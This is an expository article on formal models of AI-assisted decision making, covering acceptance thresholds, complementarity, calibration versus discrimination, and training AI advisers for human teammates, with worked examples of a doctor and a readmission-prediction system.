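# Models of AI-assisted decision making that assume perfect mental models and uniform human error, and what they predict

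## What a model of AI advice has to predict

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person sees it before making the final decision. Doctors work this way with diagnostic software, judges with estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend, and loan officers with predictions of who will repay. Formal models describe mathematically what the person knows, what the AI adds and how the person combines the two. Their main use is to predict whether the person will decide better with the advice than without it, and by how much. The advice does harm if the person follows wrong recommendations often enough on cases they would have got right alone.

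The simplest models make the strong assumptions that a person knows exactly how reliable each piece of advice is and is equally likely to err on every case.

### A doctor, an AI and 100 patients

A doctor has to decide which patients should join a support programme when they leave hospital. The programme is costly but makes readmission less likely. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduces the subject with this example. For each patient, an AI system displays a prediction (readmission or no readmission) and a confidence figure such as 95%, and the doctor looks at both before deciding. In the simplest model, from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), she can only accept the prediction or ignore it and solve the case herself.

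Suppose the doctor, working alone, makes the right decision for 80 patients out of 100, and the AI's prediction is right for 85. Performance here is the number of right decisions. Many models also subtract something for the doctor's effort and for the harm that wrong decisions cause.

There are then three performances to compare. The doctor's performance alone is her unaided performance, 80. The AI's performance alone, 85, is what the hospital would get from automation, that is, from letting the AI's answer stand with no person deciding. The last is the doctor's performance with the advice, and this is the one a model has to predict. The benefit of advice is that performance minus the unaided one. Four possible outcomes:

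| Doctor with advice | Benefit of advice | Difference from the AI alone | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | −2 | −7 | The advice did harm |
| 83 | +3 | −2 | The advice helped, but automation would do better |
| 85 | +5 | 0 | The advice helped, and automation would do as well |
| 89 | +9 | +4 | Complementarity |

Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write it as two inequalities. Let H be the doctor's unaided answer, A the AI's answer, F the final decision and X the truth. Complementarity holds when P(F = X) > P(H = X) and P(F = X) > P(A = X). The first inequality alone is human augmentation, another name for a positive benefit of advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A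 Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, also use the term impairment for a negative benefit.

A benefit from AI advice is easy to mistake for complementarity. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve just by always following it. They add that this leaves it unclear why a person should be involved, unless there are ethical or legal reasons for having one decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore compare assisted people with both unassisted people and the AI alone in *AutoAnalysis*, a running summary of trials. A hospital that must by law have a doctor decide needs to know how much the advice helps, while one that is free to automate also needs the comparison with the AI.

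Complementarity is still a rather blunt measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that it records only whether there was a gain, and ignores the gain's size and the time and effort it took. It is also relative to how well the doctor and the AI each do alone. A doctor and an AI who are each right for 55 patients, and who reach 58 together, have achieved complementarity, while the doctor with 83 in the table has not. Complementarity also can't help the doctor with the patient in front of her, because nobody can compute it without the true answers. A useful model has to predict the size of the benefit from things that can be known beforehand.

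The doctor's and the AI's solo scores are not enough to predict how many patients she will get right with its advice. A model also has to describe how she chooses when they disagree. With solo scores of 80 and 85 out of 100, they could both be right for only 65 patients and disagree about the other 35. Even if she always keeps an answer they share, she could then finish anywhere from 65, if she takes the wrong side in every disagreement, to 100, if she takes the right side every time.

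### What it means to know the AI

Much of that choice depends on the doctor's mental model of the AI. Steyvers and Kumar use the term broadly, for a person's beliefs about the AI and expectations of working with it. In models of advice, it refers more narrowly to what the person believes about how reliable the AI is, overall and case by case.

"Overall" and "case by case" differ because the AI can be more accurate for some patients than for others. Suppose it displays 95% confidence for 60 of the patients in the example, and 57 of these predictions are right. For the other 40 it displays 70% confidence, and 28 are right, which gives the same total of 85.

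These figures are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the recommendations given at 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. The usual symbol for the AI's confidence in its recommendation is p. Some papers, including *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), instead use the probability of one particular outcome, which can be converted to p. If the AI puts the chance of readmission at 10%, its recommendation is "no readmission" and p is 90%.

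Suppose first that the doctor is right 80% of the time and knows only the AI's average accuracy, which is 85%. Every prediction then looks equally reliable to her, so her best policy is to accept them all, which gives her 85% accuracy, the same as automation. As long as her own chance of being right is the same for every patient, knowing the AI's average accuracy can improve her accuracy but cannot produce complementarity.

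She does better if she knows how reliable the AI is on each case. She accepts the 60 predictions at 95% and gets 57 right. She solves the other 40 herself, because her 80% accuracy is higher than the AI's 70%, and can expect to get 32 right. The total is 89, as shown in the bottom row of the table. She still accepts three wrong predictions and cannot tell which ones they are.

Knowing which answers are wrong is a much stronger kind of knowledge. A doctor who had it would reverse the AI's 15 wrong predictions and, because there are only two possible answers, would be right for all 100 patients. If there were more than two, she would have to solve those 15 cases herself and could expect to be right for 97 patients in total.

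The literature does not always distinguish between two senses of "perfect mental model." In Bansal and colleagues' paper on backward compatibility, a person with a perfect mental model knows whether the AI will be right on each input. In their later model, the person knows only the true probability that each recommendation is correct, not which recommendations are wrong. This weaker sense is the relevant one for the simplest models.

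A user can rarely know exactly which of an AI's answers are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. If the AI errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, a doctor can learn the rule and know which answers are wrong. If it errs on 90% of those patients, the rule gives her only the probability that an answer is wrong. This can happen because the doctor and the AI have different information about the patients, so two patients who look alike to her may differ in the AI's data.

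The same distinction matters when judging how well a person uses advice. Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition fails to separate forming correct beliefs about how likely the AI is to be right from deciding well on the case given those beliefs. By the common definition, our doctor relied too much on the AI for three of the 60 high-confidence patients, but anyone with her information should have accepted those predictions too. A forecast that assumes she could have avoided the three errors puts her at 92 instead of 89, although she has no way of reaching 92.

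### What calibration leaves out

Calibrated confidence alone does not get the doctor to 89. If the AI had shown 85% confidence for every patient, it would still have been calibrated, because 85 of its 100 predictions are right. But the doctor would have learned nothing about individual patients beyond that average, and her best score would have dropped back to 85.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a system that attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, their term for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues' formal set-up has the same limiting case, in which an AI assessment that always equals the overall frequency of the outcome is calibrated but contains no information. *Towards a Science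 of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes such a system as giving a false sense of reliability, because its average confidence is accurate but users get no warning about which tasks are likely to fail. So even a perfect mental model of the AI does not guarantee that a user can tell which answers to trust if the AI's reliability hardly varies from case to case, or varies in ways that its confidence does not reflect.

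Calibration is a property of the AI's confidence figures, whereas a mental model consists of the doctor's beliefs about the AI. A doctor who distrusts well-calibrated figures has an imperfect mental model. Another doctor may have learned from experience that an overconfident system is right only 80% of the time when it displays "95%". If she corrects the figures accurately at every level, her mental model is perfect even though the system is badly calibrated. The simplest model assumes that the displayed confidence is accurate and that the doctor believes it.

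### Why people model the benefit

A hospital that runs a trial instead of using a model learns about only one design, with a particular AI, a particular group of doctors and one way of displaying the AI's confidence. If the confidence comes in ten levels, and at each level the hospital can automate the decision, show the doctor the advice or let her work alone, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies. Replacing the percentage with a red, yellow or green light would add more. Agarwal and colleagues call searching this space by experiment impractical. Their approach uses data on how accurately people decide at each level of AI confidence to predict how well those people would do under untested policies. The approach can also estimate what a newer AI would achieve with the same people, without a new experiment.

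Intuition is most likely to fail when the AI changes. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor has worked for a year with a system that is 95% accurate, and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor, who does not know about the new errors, may now make wrong decisions that she would not have made before. In such a case, anyone who predicts her performance from the AI's accuracy will get the direction of the change wrong, while a model that includes her beliefs might get it right.

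### The two assumptions, and the order in which to relax them

Uniform human error is the assumption that the person has the same chance a, high or low, of being right on every case they solve. In the example a is 0.8, so we credited the doctor with 32 right decisions among the 40 low-confidence patients. If the patients who are difficult for the AI are also difficult for her, 32 is too high.

The assumption of a perfect mental model did its work one step earlier, when she accepted exactly the 60 predictions that deserved it.

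Bansal and colleagues state both assumptions and regard their model as a first step. They also list what a fuller model would need to account for. Some people will not always choose the better option. Some will judge the AI by signs other than its confidence, like a driver who overrides a car's autopilot in sun glare. Many will combine the AI's output with their own reasoning, whereas the simple model assumes they choose one or the other. Beliefs about the AI also change with experience and differ between people.

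Relaxing the assumptions one at a time makes it easier to tell which of them is responsible for a failed prediction. Uniform human error is the natural one to drop first, because a hospital can check it against a doctor's unaided decisions before any AI arrives. The next is the assumption that she has a perfect mental model of the AI. Once she can combine the advice with her own evidence, the assumption that the AI adds something new also needs checking. Often the doctor and the AI have used the same test results, and a doctor who counts them twice will be surer than she should be. A different approach ignores her reasoning and counts who was right when she and the AI disagreed. One can then ask when to show advice and when to automate, and compare the predictions with trial results.

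## Start with the simplest model: accept the advice or solve the case

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues assign a payoff to each possible outcome of the doctor's choice between accepting the AI's advice and solving the case herself. The model's predictions follow from those payoffs and a few assumptions about the doctor.

### The payoffs and the assumptions

| Her choice | The decision is right | The decision is wrong |
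|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case | 1 − k | −β − k |

A right decision earns 1 unit and a wrong one loses β, the error penalty. If the doctor solves the case herself, the model subtracts a further k, the effort cost, whether or not her answer is right. Accepting the advice has no such deduction. The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter. The paper's main experiments set β to 1, so a wrong decision loses as much as a right one earns. They set k to 0.5, so the doctor's time and effort on one patient take away half the value of a right decision, which is a lot.

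When the doctor solves a case, she ignores the recommendation, so a wrong one she has already read cannot sway her. She also cannot take a 75% recommendation as a hint and then examine the patient briefly.

Human error is uniform, so a clinician who solves a case herself has the same chance, *a*, of being right for every patient. She has a perfect mental model of the AI, so she can use its displayed confidence, *p*, as the chance that its recommendation is right. She is also rational in the economist's sense, meaning that she accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself depending on which has the higher average payoff.

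### The acceptance threshold

If she accepts a recommendation with confidence p, she earns 1 with probability p and loses β with probability 1 − p. Her average payoff is

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β.

If she solves the case, she is right with probability a and pays k either way:

a − (1 − a)β − k = (1 + β)a − β − k.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when (1 + β)p ≥ (1 + β)a − k. Dividing by 1 + β gives the rule

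p ≥ a − k/(1 + β).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the lowest confidence at which she accepts. A right decision is worth 1 + β more than a wrong one, so k/(1 + β) is the largest drop in the chance of being right that she will tolerate to save herself the work. When k = 0, the threshold equals a, and she accepts whenever the AI is at least as reliable as she is. The threshold never rises above a, so she never turns down advice more reliable than her own judgement.

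Because she takes the better option at every level of confidence, her average utility with advice cannot fall below her unaided utility or the AI's alone. The model therefore rules out harm, measured by utility, before anyone looks at data, though her accuracy can still fall.

### A worked example

Take a doctor who is right for 90% of patients of every kind, and a calibrated AI that displays 95% confidence for half of them, 75% for another 30% and 55% for the last 20%. With β = 1 and k = 0.5, her threshold is 0.9 − 0.5/2 = 0.65. For 100 patients, the model gives:

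| Patients | AI's confidence | Average utility if she accepts | Average utility if she solves | Her choice | Right decisions expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.30 | Accept | 47.5 |
| 30 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.30 | Accept | 22.5 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Solve | 18 |

She makes 88 right decisions with the advice, and her average utility is 0.66. The next table compares this with working alone and with automation, and adds the case in which her effort doesn't reduce her utility.

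| | Accuracy, k = 0.5 | Utility, k = 0.5 | Accuracy, k = 0 | Utility, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 90% | 0.30 | 90% | 0.80 |
| AI alone | 81% | 0.62 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Doctor with advice | 88% | 0.66 | 92.5% | 0.85 |

With k = 0.5, the advice more than doubles her utility even though it makes her less accurate, because she solves far fewer cases. Average utility equals (1 + β) times accuracy, minus β, minus k times the share of cases she solves. Losing two points of accuracy lowers it by 0.04, and not having to solve 80 of the 100 cases raises it by 0.40, for a net gain of 0.36.

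Whether this counts as complementarity depends on the measure. The doctor with advice achieves higher utility than either the doctor or the AI alone, but lower accuracy than she would unaided. Researchers who counted only correct decisions in a trial would conclude that the advice had harmed her performance, even though she made no mistake in using it.

When k is 0, the threshold rises to 0.90. She accepts only the 95% recommendations and solves the other 50 cases herself, reaching 92.5% accuracy and a utility of 0.85. The result now shows complementarity in both accuracy and utility.

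Between these two settings, her accuracy changes in jumps. As k rises from 0, nothing changes until it reaches 0.3, where she starts to accept the 75% recommendations and her accuracy drops to 88%. At 0.7 she accepts everything and is exactly as accurate as the AI, at 81%. Raising the error penalty β has the opposite effect. With k at 0.5, she goes back to solving the 75% cases once β passes about 2.3. So a forecaster who knows exactly how accurate the doctor and the AI are on every kind of case, but doesn't know k, cannot predict whether the advice will raise her accuracy to 92.5% or cut it to 81%. Effort cost is also the hardest of these quantities to measure.

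### When saving effort counts as overreliance

At confidence levels between the threshold and a (here 65% to 90%), the doctor knowingly accepts advice that is less reliable than her own judgement. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) calls this overreliance and attributes it to the incentives. The paper rederives the threshold with a general reward γ for a right decision, in place of the 1 in the payoff table, and gets a − k/(γ + β). Even a rational person with full information therefore follows an AI that is less reliable than they are, unless solving the case takes no effort.

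The proposed remedy is a bonus θ for people who solve a case themselves and get it right. This changes the threshold to a + (θa − k)/(γ + β), so a bonus of k/a returns it to a. For the doctor in the example, that bonus is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 units. She would then solve the 75% cases herself and reach 92.5% accuracy.

Whether the hospital should want this depends on who bears the burden of the extra effort. The 4.5 additional right decisions are worth 9 units to the hospital, but solving 30 more cases takes 15 units of the doctor's effort, so utility before any bonus is paid falls from 0.66 to 0.60. If other patients are waiting for her time, she was right to accept the weaker advice. The bonus makes sense if k is mostly a private inconvenience to her, or if the hospital minds errors more than she does. Calling her acceptance *overreliance* is fair in those two cases but misleading when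 other patients need her time.

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who each had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs with AI advice and a display of the AI's confidence in four bands. People tend to beat the AI on ten of the images, the AI tends to beat people on another ten, and they do about equally well on the rest. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third could earn a 6-pence bonus on top of the 3, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved performance with advice. The flat 3-pence bonus led people to game the scheme for extra payment at the expense of performance. So people respond to the payoffs roughly as the threshold suggests, although the model doesn't account for the gaming.

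### Why the most accurate AI need not be the best adviser

The threshold splits the cases into an accept region, where the AI's answer becomes the decision, and a solve region, where nobody uses it. The AI's accuracy in the solve region therefore doesn't affect the doctor's performance. In the example, an update that raised the AI's accuracy on the last 20 patients from 55% to 64% would raise its overall accuracy by almost two percentage points but would not change her performance.

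Bansal and colleagues draw the model's main prediction from this, that the most accurate AI is not always the best one to take advice from. Suppose the hospital can replace its 81% AI with one that displays 95% confidence for 65 patients and is no better than a coin flip for the other 35. The new AI is right for only 79.25% of patients. But the doctor accepts its 95%-confidence recommendations and solves the other cases herself, which raises her utility from 0.66 to 0.69 and her accuracy from 88% to 93.25%.

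A more accurate AI can also lower the doctor's utility. An AI that is right 82% of the time and shows 82% confidence for every patient is more accurate than the original. But because 82% is above the doctor's threshold, she accepts all its recommendations, and her utility is only 0.64.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be in a closely related model, where the person decides whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. She knows only which category the case belongs to and whether she or the AI does better in that category on average. The model ignores effort. The right answer is a number, and performance is measured by squared error, so lower is better.

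In their small example, the person can distinguish four categories and the AI four others, which makes 16 equally likely situations. In one of the person's categories the right answer is always 40, so she needs no help there. In the other three, the answer depends mainly on the AI's category. An AI designed to minimize its own average error across all 16 situations has an error of 202. When the person hands over the three difficult categories to this AI, the error of the two together is 54.5. If the designer instead optimizes the AI for only those three categories, its own average error rises to about 268 because it performs very badly in the category the person keeps, but the error of the two together falls to about 5.3.

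Greenwood and colleagues prove that this gap has no upper limit. In some families of problems, the team with the best standalone AI does worse and worse while the team with the best-designed AI keeps a constant error. They also show that finding the best design is computationally hard in general. One shortcut is to see which cases people hand over, retrain the AI on those cases, and repeat until the design stops improving. The resulting design may not be the best available, but it often did quite well in their simulations.

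### Retraining an AI for the person who uses it

Proving that a better adviser can exist is easier than training one. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Log-loss counts every training case, including those the doctor will solve anyway. Bansal and colleagues replaced it with an objective based on the expected utility of the person and AI together. This objective is flat in the solve region because the AI's predictions there don't affect the outcome.

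The flatness caused a problem at the start of training. Training makes small changes that improve the objective, but a classifier with random starting values tends to have low confidence in all its predictions. All its cases then lie in the solve region, where small changes don't affect the objective, so it never learns. The experiments therefore started from a classifier already trained with log-loss.

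The experiments used six datasets. Scenario1 and Moons are synthetic, with two features and 10,000 cases each. The others cover credit (German, with 1,000 cases, and Fico, with 9,861), reoffending (Recidivism, with 6,172) and deaths in hospital (MIMIC, with 21,139). In the main setting, β is 1, k is 0.5 and a is 1, meaning the person is always right. These values give a threshold of 0.75 and a utility of 0.5 for a person working alone. The table gives expected utilities for linear classifiers, averaged over 50 runs. Its last two columns give the gain from retraining when only a or only β changes.

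| Dataset | Log-loss | Retrained | Gain | Gain if a = 0.8 | Gain if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.524 | 0.626 | 0.102 | 0.324 | 0 |
| Moons | 0.687 | 0.766 | 0.079 | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| MIMIC | 0.694 | 0.760 | 0.066 | 0.127 | 0 |
| Recidivism | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.015 | 0.073 | 0.001 |
| Fico | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.019 |
| German | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.118 |

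(For Scenario1 the running text of the paper puts the retrained figure at 0.606, but its tables consistently give a gain of 0.102.)

The gains came about as the model suggests. On Scenario1 and MIMIC, the retrained classifier gave up accuracy on uncertain cases and made more high-confidence predictions, so the person would accept more of its correct answers. An earlier draft of the paper, which used the logarithm of the utility as its objective, shows how much accuracy could fall. The linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 86% to 70% on Scenario1, by one point on Moons, and by less than half a point on the four real datasets. Neural networks, which can fit more complicated patterns, had less room for this tradeoff. Their accuracy fell by four points on Scenario1 and two on German, rose by one on Fico, and hardly changed elsewhere. Their utility never rose by more than 0.018.

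That pattern makes sense because only an AI too simple to do well on every case has to do worse on some to do better on others. Developers can therefore expect less from this kind of retraining as the AI gets stronger.

Gains were larger for less accurate people on all six datasets. At a = 0.8 the threshold drops to 0.55 and the person accepts far more recommendations, so a better AI can improve more decisions. The effect of the error penalty is less clear. The paper reports that gains shrink on most datasets as the penalty rises, but between β = 1 and β = 5 they shrink on three and grow on three, with the largest growth on German. The higher penalty shrinks the accept region by moving the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.92, but it also makes each remaining wrong recommendation count for more, so removing one brings a larger gain.

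The results were different on Fico and Recidivism, where retraining left the classifier with low confidence on every case, so the person solved them all and scored 0.5, the same as without any AI. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an AI can be 73% accurate, as the Fico one was, and still not be worth deploying. But the scores before retraining were 0.487 and 0.485, and a rational person with a calibrated adviser cannot do worse than they would alone, so either the classifiers' confidence was miscalibrated or the measure was wrong.

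### Why expected utility rose and empirical utility often fell

The utilities in the table are expected utilities, calculated from the probabilities that the AI assigns. Empirical utility instead averages the payoffs from decisions based on whether they were actually right or wrong. A hospital would experience the empirical utility, which often fell after retraining.

The optimisation got stuck in the flat region, which partly explains the mismatch. To check for other causes, Bansal and colleagues ruled out the optimiser by searching exhaustively through the possible classifiers for two-dimensional data. The mismatch remained, and the search for the highest expected utility still missed classifiers with higher empirical utility. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a loss-metric mismatch, a known problem in machine learning in which training improves a different quantity from the one people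 care about.

One cause of the mismatch is in the paper's equation 5, which scores an accepted recommendation using the probability the AI gave to the true answer instead of the probability that the recommendation is right. These probabilities have different averages. If a calibrated AI is 75% confident in one of two possible answers, its recommendation is right 75% of the time, and in those cases it gave the true answer a probability of 0.75. In the other 25% of cases, it gave the true answer 0.25. The average probability it gave to the true answer is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is lower than the 0.75 probability that its recommendation is right.

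At confidence p, the formula uses p² + (1 − p)² instead of p as the chance of being right. This understates the chance by (2p − 1)(1 − p), a gap that is zero at 50% and 100% and largest at 75%, the acceptance threshold in the main experiments. Accepting a recommendation at 75% is worth 0.50 on average, the same as solving the case, but the formula scores it at only 0.25. The score does not reach 0.50 until p is about 85%. Recommendations that the person rightly accepts between 75% and 85% therefore score less than solving the case would, and a classifier with many of them can score below 0.5 even if it is perfectly calibrated.

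This may well have happened on Fico and Recidivism. The earlier draft reports utilities of 0.58 and 0.53 for the same log-loss classifiers, both higher than the person would get alone. These may be averages of actual payoffs, which would explain why they are so much higher than the later figures. If so, the advice was worth having on both datasets, and the retraining removed that benefit.

The doctor with a = 0.9 shows how the two utilities can differ. In the table below, the AI's accuracy on the middle group of 30 patients stays at 75%, and only the confidence it displays for them changes.

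| Confidence displayed for the 30 patients | What she does with them | Expected utility by the paper's formula | Utility she really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (calibrated) | Accepts | 0.540 | 0.66 |
| 60% | Solves | 0.555 | 0.60 |
| 100% | Accepts | 0.615 | 0.66 |

Displaying 60% raises the score but lowers her real utility, because she now spends effort on cases that were better left to the AI. Displaying 100% raises the score further but changes nothing in the clinic. Training to increase the score will tend to produce both kinds of change.

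*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, illustrates the same incentive with a meteorologist. Suppose you pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. She does best by forecasting a 100% chance of rain whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not. If you instead pay her by the logarithm of that probability, she does best by reporting what she believes. Log-loss is equivalent to this second scheme. So when developers replace it with the utility objective, they also remove the reward for accurate confidence in the accept region, which the doctor's mental model depends on.

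This problem is hard to fix. Scoring each accepted recommendation by the AI's confidence p would be correct for a calibrated AI, but training would then push every confidence to 100%. Scoring by whether the recommendation was right gives the empirical utility, which the authors found that gradual training could not optimise effectively. The argument that a less accurate AI can be the better adviser is unaffected, because it needs only the threshold. But the gains in the table are poor evidence of how much better off a real user would be.

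### What happens with people

Bansal and colleagues modelled the user as a formula with fixed a, k and β, and tested no human subjects. Mahmood, Lu and Yin tested a similar idea with real people in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. They criticised the original model for assuming that the user is rational and equally accurate on every case. In their own model, the user accepts the AI's answer when the user's confidence is below some level, whatever the AI's confidence. They therefore trained an image classifier to give more weight to pictures that people find difficult.

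The pictures showed five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. In an experiment with 130 people, the specially trained AI was less accurate than the standard one (67% against 73%), but people who had its advice were right more often (75% against 68%). On the dogs, the specially trained AI was ten percentage points more accurate, and people did nine points better with it. On the objects, it was 63% accurate while the standard AI was 86% accurate, but people still scored 86% with its advice, against 82% with the standard AI's.

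This is good evidence that the main prediction can hold outside a simulation. But Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both AIs early, at about the accuracy of an unaided person, because a fully trained classifier would have been so accurate on these pictures that people would have had little to add. The experiment therefore shows only which of two deliberately weakened AIs gives better advice. A developer who could deploy a fully trained AI would face a different choice.

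In the accept-or-solve model, people go on listening to an AI that is often wrong about things they know, because its errors in the solve region have no effect. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) instead assumes that the more often the AI contradicts people where they feel sure, the less likely they are to follow it where they don't. If so, an AI that gives up accuracy on easy cases loses influence over difficult ones. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, no single model can be the best possible at both agreeing with people and correcting them, and it proposes using two. One learns to agree with people where they are confident, the other learns to be right where they are not, and the user sees the answer of whichever model is more confident on the case.

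They tested this on the same set of pictures, simulating decisions based on real people's accuracy and agreement. People alone were right 65.1% of the time. They reached 69.1% with a standard AI, 70.9% with one model trained for the team, and 75.1% with the pair of models. The pair on its own was right 82.6% of the time, more than seven points better than people using it, so the combination did not achieve complementarity. The results also don't support using less accurate advisers, because the most accurate system in the comparison gave the best advice. Whether trust really declines like this depends on what people come to believe about the AI. Mahmood and colleagues saw no sign of such a decline, but each of their participants judged only 18 pictures.

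### The authors' own limits and extensions

Bansal and colleagues suggest ways to make their user more realistic. One is to replace certain acceptance above the threshold with a probability below 1, estimated from past behaviour, because people do not always choose the better option. In the worked example, the doctor's utility with advice is 0.66, only 0.04 above automation. If she solves more than about one in nine of the cases where she ought to accept the recommendation, automation has the higher utility. Her accuracy still rises slightly, because she is more accurate than the AI on the 75% cases.

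For users who judge the AI by features of the case rather than by its displayed confidence, the researchers propose keeping the same two-part structure. The payoff is the human one when the user's mental model leads them to solve the case, and the AI's otherwise. The main difficulty is learning when each user would solve the case and when they would accept the advice. The researchers expect the resulting objective to have even more flat stretches and dead ends than the one they struggled with before. They offer no comparable method for people who combine the AI's answer with their own evidence.

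They also warn against using the acceptance rule as a guide to good practice. A doctor who follows it stops thinking about a patient as soon as the AI is confident enough. If the patients change, or the AI fails in a new way, its confidence may stay high while its accuracy drops, and under the rule she has no reason to check. Wrong estimates of the penalties are also dangerous. Suppose the doctor in the example works with β = 1 when the true value is 5. She keeps accepting the 75% recommendations and loses an average of 0.5 on each, when solving the case herself would lose only 0.1.

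## Measure where the person makes mistakes

A doctor who is right for 90% of her patients may be right for 98% of one kind and 75% of another. The accept-or-solve model assumes uniform human error, which rules out such differences. To check that assumption, a hospital can run the AI on old records, group the patients by the confidence the AI would have displayed, and count how often her decisions were right in each group.

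In the running example, with k = 0.5 and β = 1, the AI displays 95% confidence for 50 patients, 75% for 30 and 55% for 20. Here are three doctors who are all right for 90% of patients overall:

| Her accuracy on the 95%, 75% and 55% cases | Utility if she goes by her average | Utility if she knows all three figures |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 96%, 90%, 75% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 88%, 88%, 98% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

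The uniform model predicts 0.66 for all the doctors. That is too high for the second doctor, who makes more mistakes on the same patients as the AI, and too low for the third, who is most accurate on the patients the AI most often gets wrong.

If a doctor goes by her average accuracy, the error in the prediction is (1 + β) times the share of cases she solves herself, times her accuracy on those cases minus her average accuracy. For the second doctor, this is 2 × 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.90) = −0.06. A forecaster who can measure a doctor's accuracy on only one group of cases should therefore choose the cases she will keep solving herself.

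The second doctor's utility rises slightly if she knows her weak spot. Solving one of the last 20 cases gives her an average utility of 2 × 0.75 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, and accepting the recommendation gives her 0.10. So she should accept the recommendation on those cases too, and therefore on every case. Her utility is then 0.62, the same as automation, but her accuracy falls from 85% to 81%.

Without an effort cost, a doctor who relies on her average accuracy can make worse decisions with advice than without it. The second doctor is more accurate than the AI on every kind of case, so the advice cannot improve her decisions. But if she believes she is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, she accepts the AI's 95% recommendations for patients on whom she would have been right 96% of the time. Her accuracy falls to 89.5%, half a point below her unaided performance, while the uniform model predicts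 92.5%. The model's guarantee that advice never lowers utility depends on her knowing both her own accuracy and the AI's.

### When a combination can beat both

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out what these differences between cases allow in general. They divide cases into kinds and measure performance by loss, which can be the share of wrong decisions or any other measure of error. For cases of kind i, let hᵢ be the person's loss alone, mᵢ the AI's loss alone and sᵢ the share of all cases. The loss of the person with advice is then

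(1 − wᵢ)mᵢ + wᵢhᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight on the person's own judgement, between 0 and 1. Accepting the advice is a weight of 0 and solving the case is a weight of 1. The formula assumes that within any one kind of case, the person with advice never does better than the better of the two or worse than the worse.

Suppose the AI has the lower average loss. Subtracting that average from the average loss with advice leaves

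Σ sᵢwᵢ(hᵢ − mᵢ),

and complementarity requires this sum to be negative. If the AI is at least as good as the person on every kind of case, no term is negative and complementarity is impossible. The mirror image of the argument covers a person who is at least as good as the AI everywhere. Complementarity is also impossible if the weight w is the same for every kind of case, because the sum is then w times the difference between the two averages, which is not negative. Donahue and colleagues extend this to every combining rule that is convex in the two losses.

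The second doctor in the table illustrates the first result for both accuracy and utility. She is more accurate than the AI on all three kinds of case, so complementarity in accuracy is impossible. Once we count her effort, accepting the AI's answer is worth more than solving the case herself for all three kinds, so complementarity in utility is impossible too.

The constant-weight result is easy to overinterpret because Donahue and colleagues' model averages losses instead of estimates. This assumption rules out the gains that can come from averaging estimates. For example, when two people estimate a temperature with independent errors, the average of their estimates can often be more accurate than either one.

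Three scenarios from the paper show how little we can learn from overall averages. Doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while the algorithm is off by 0.5. Patients are split evenly between two kinds, and the average weight given to the doctor is 0.5 in every scenario.

| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on the doctor | Average loss with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
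| Scenario 1 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Scenario 2 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Scenario 3 | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the first scenario, the doctors trust themselves where they are weak, and do worse than either they or the algorithm would alone. In the second, they no longer make this mistake, but the differences between the kinds of case are too small for them to outperform the algorithm. In the third, the weights are the same as in the second, but the differences are large enough that the doctors do outperform it.

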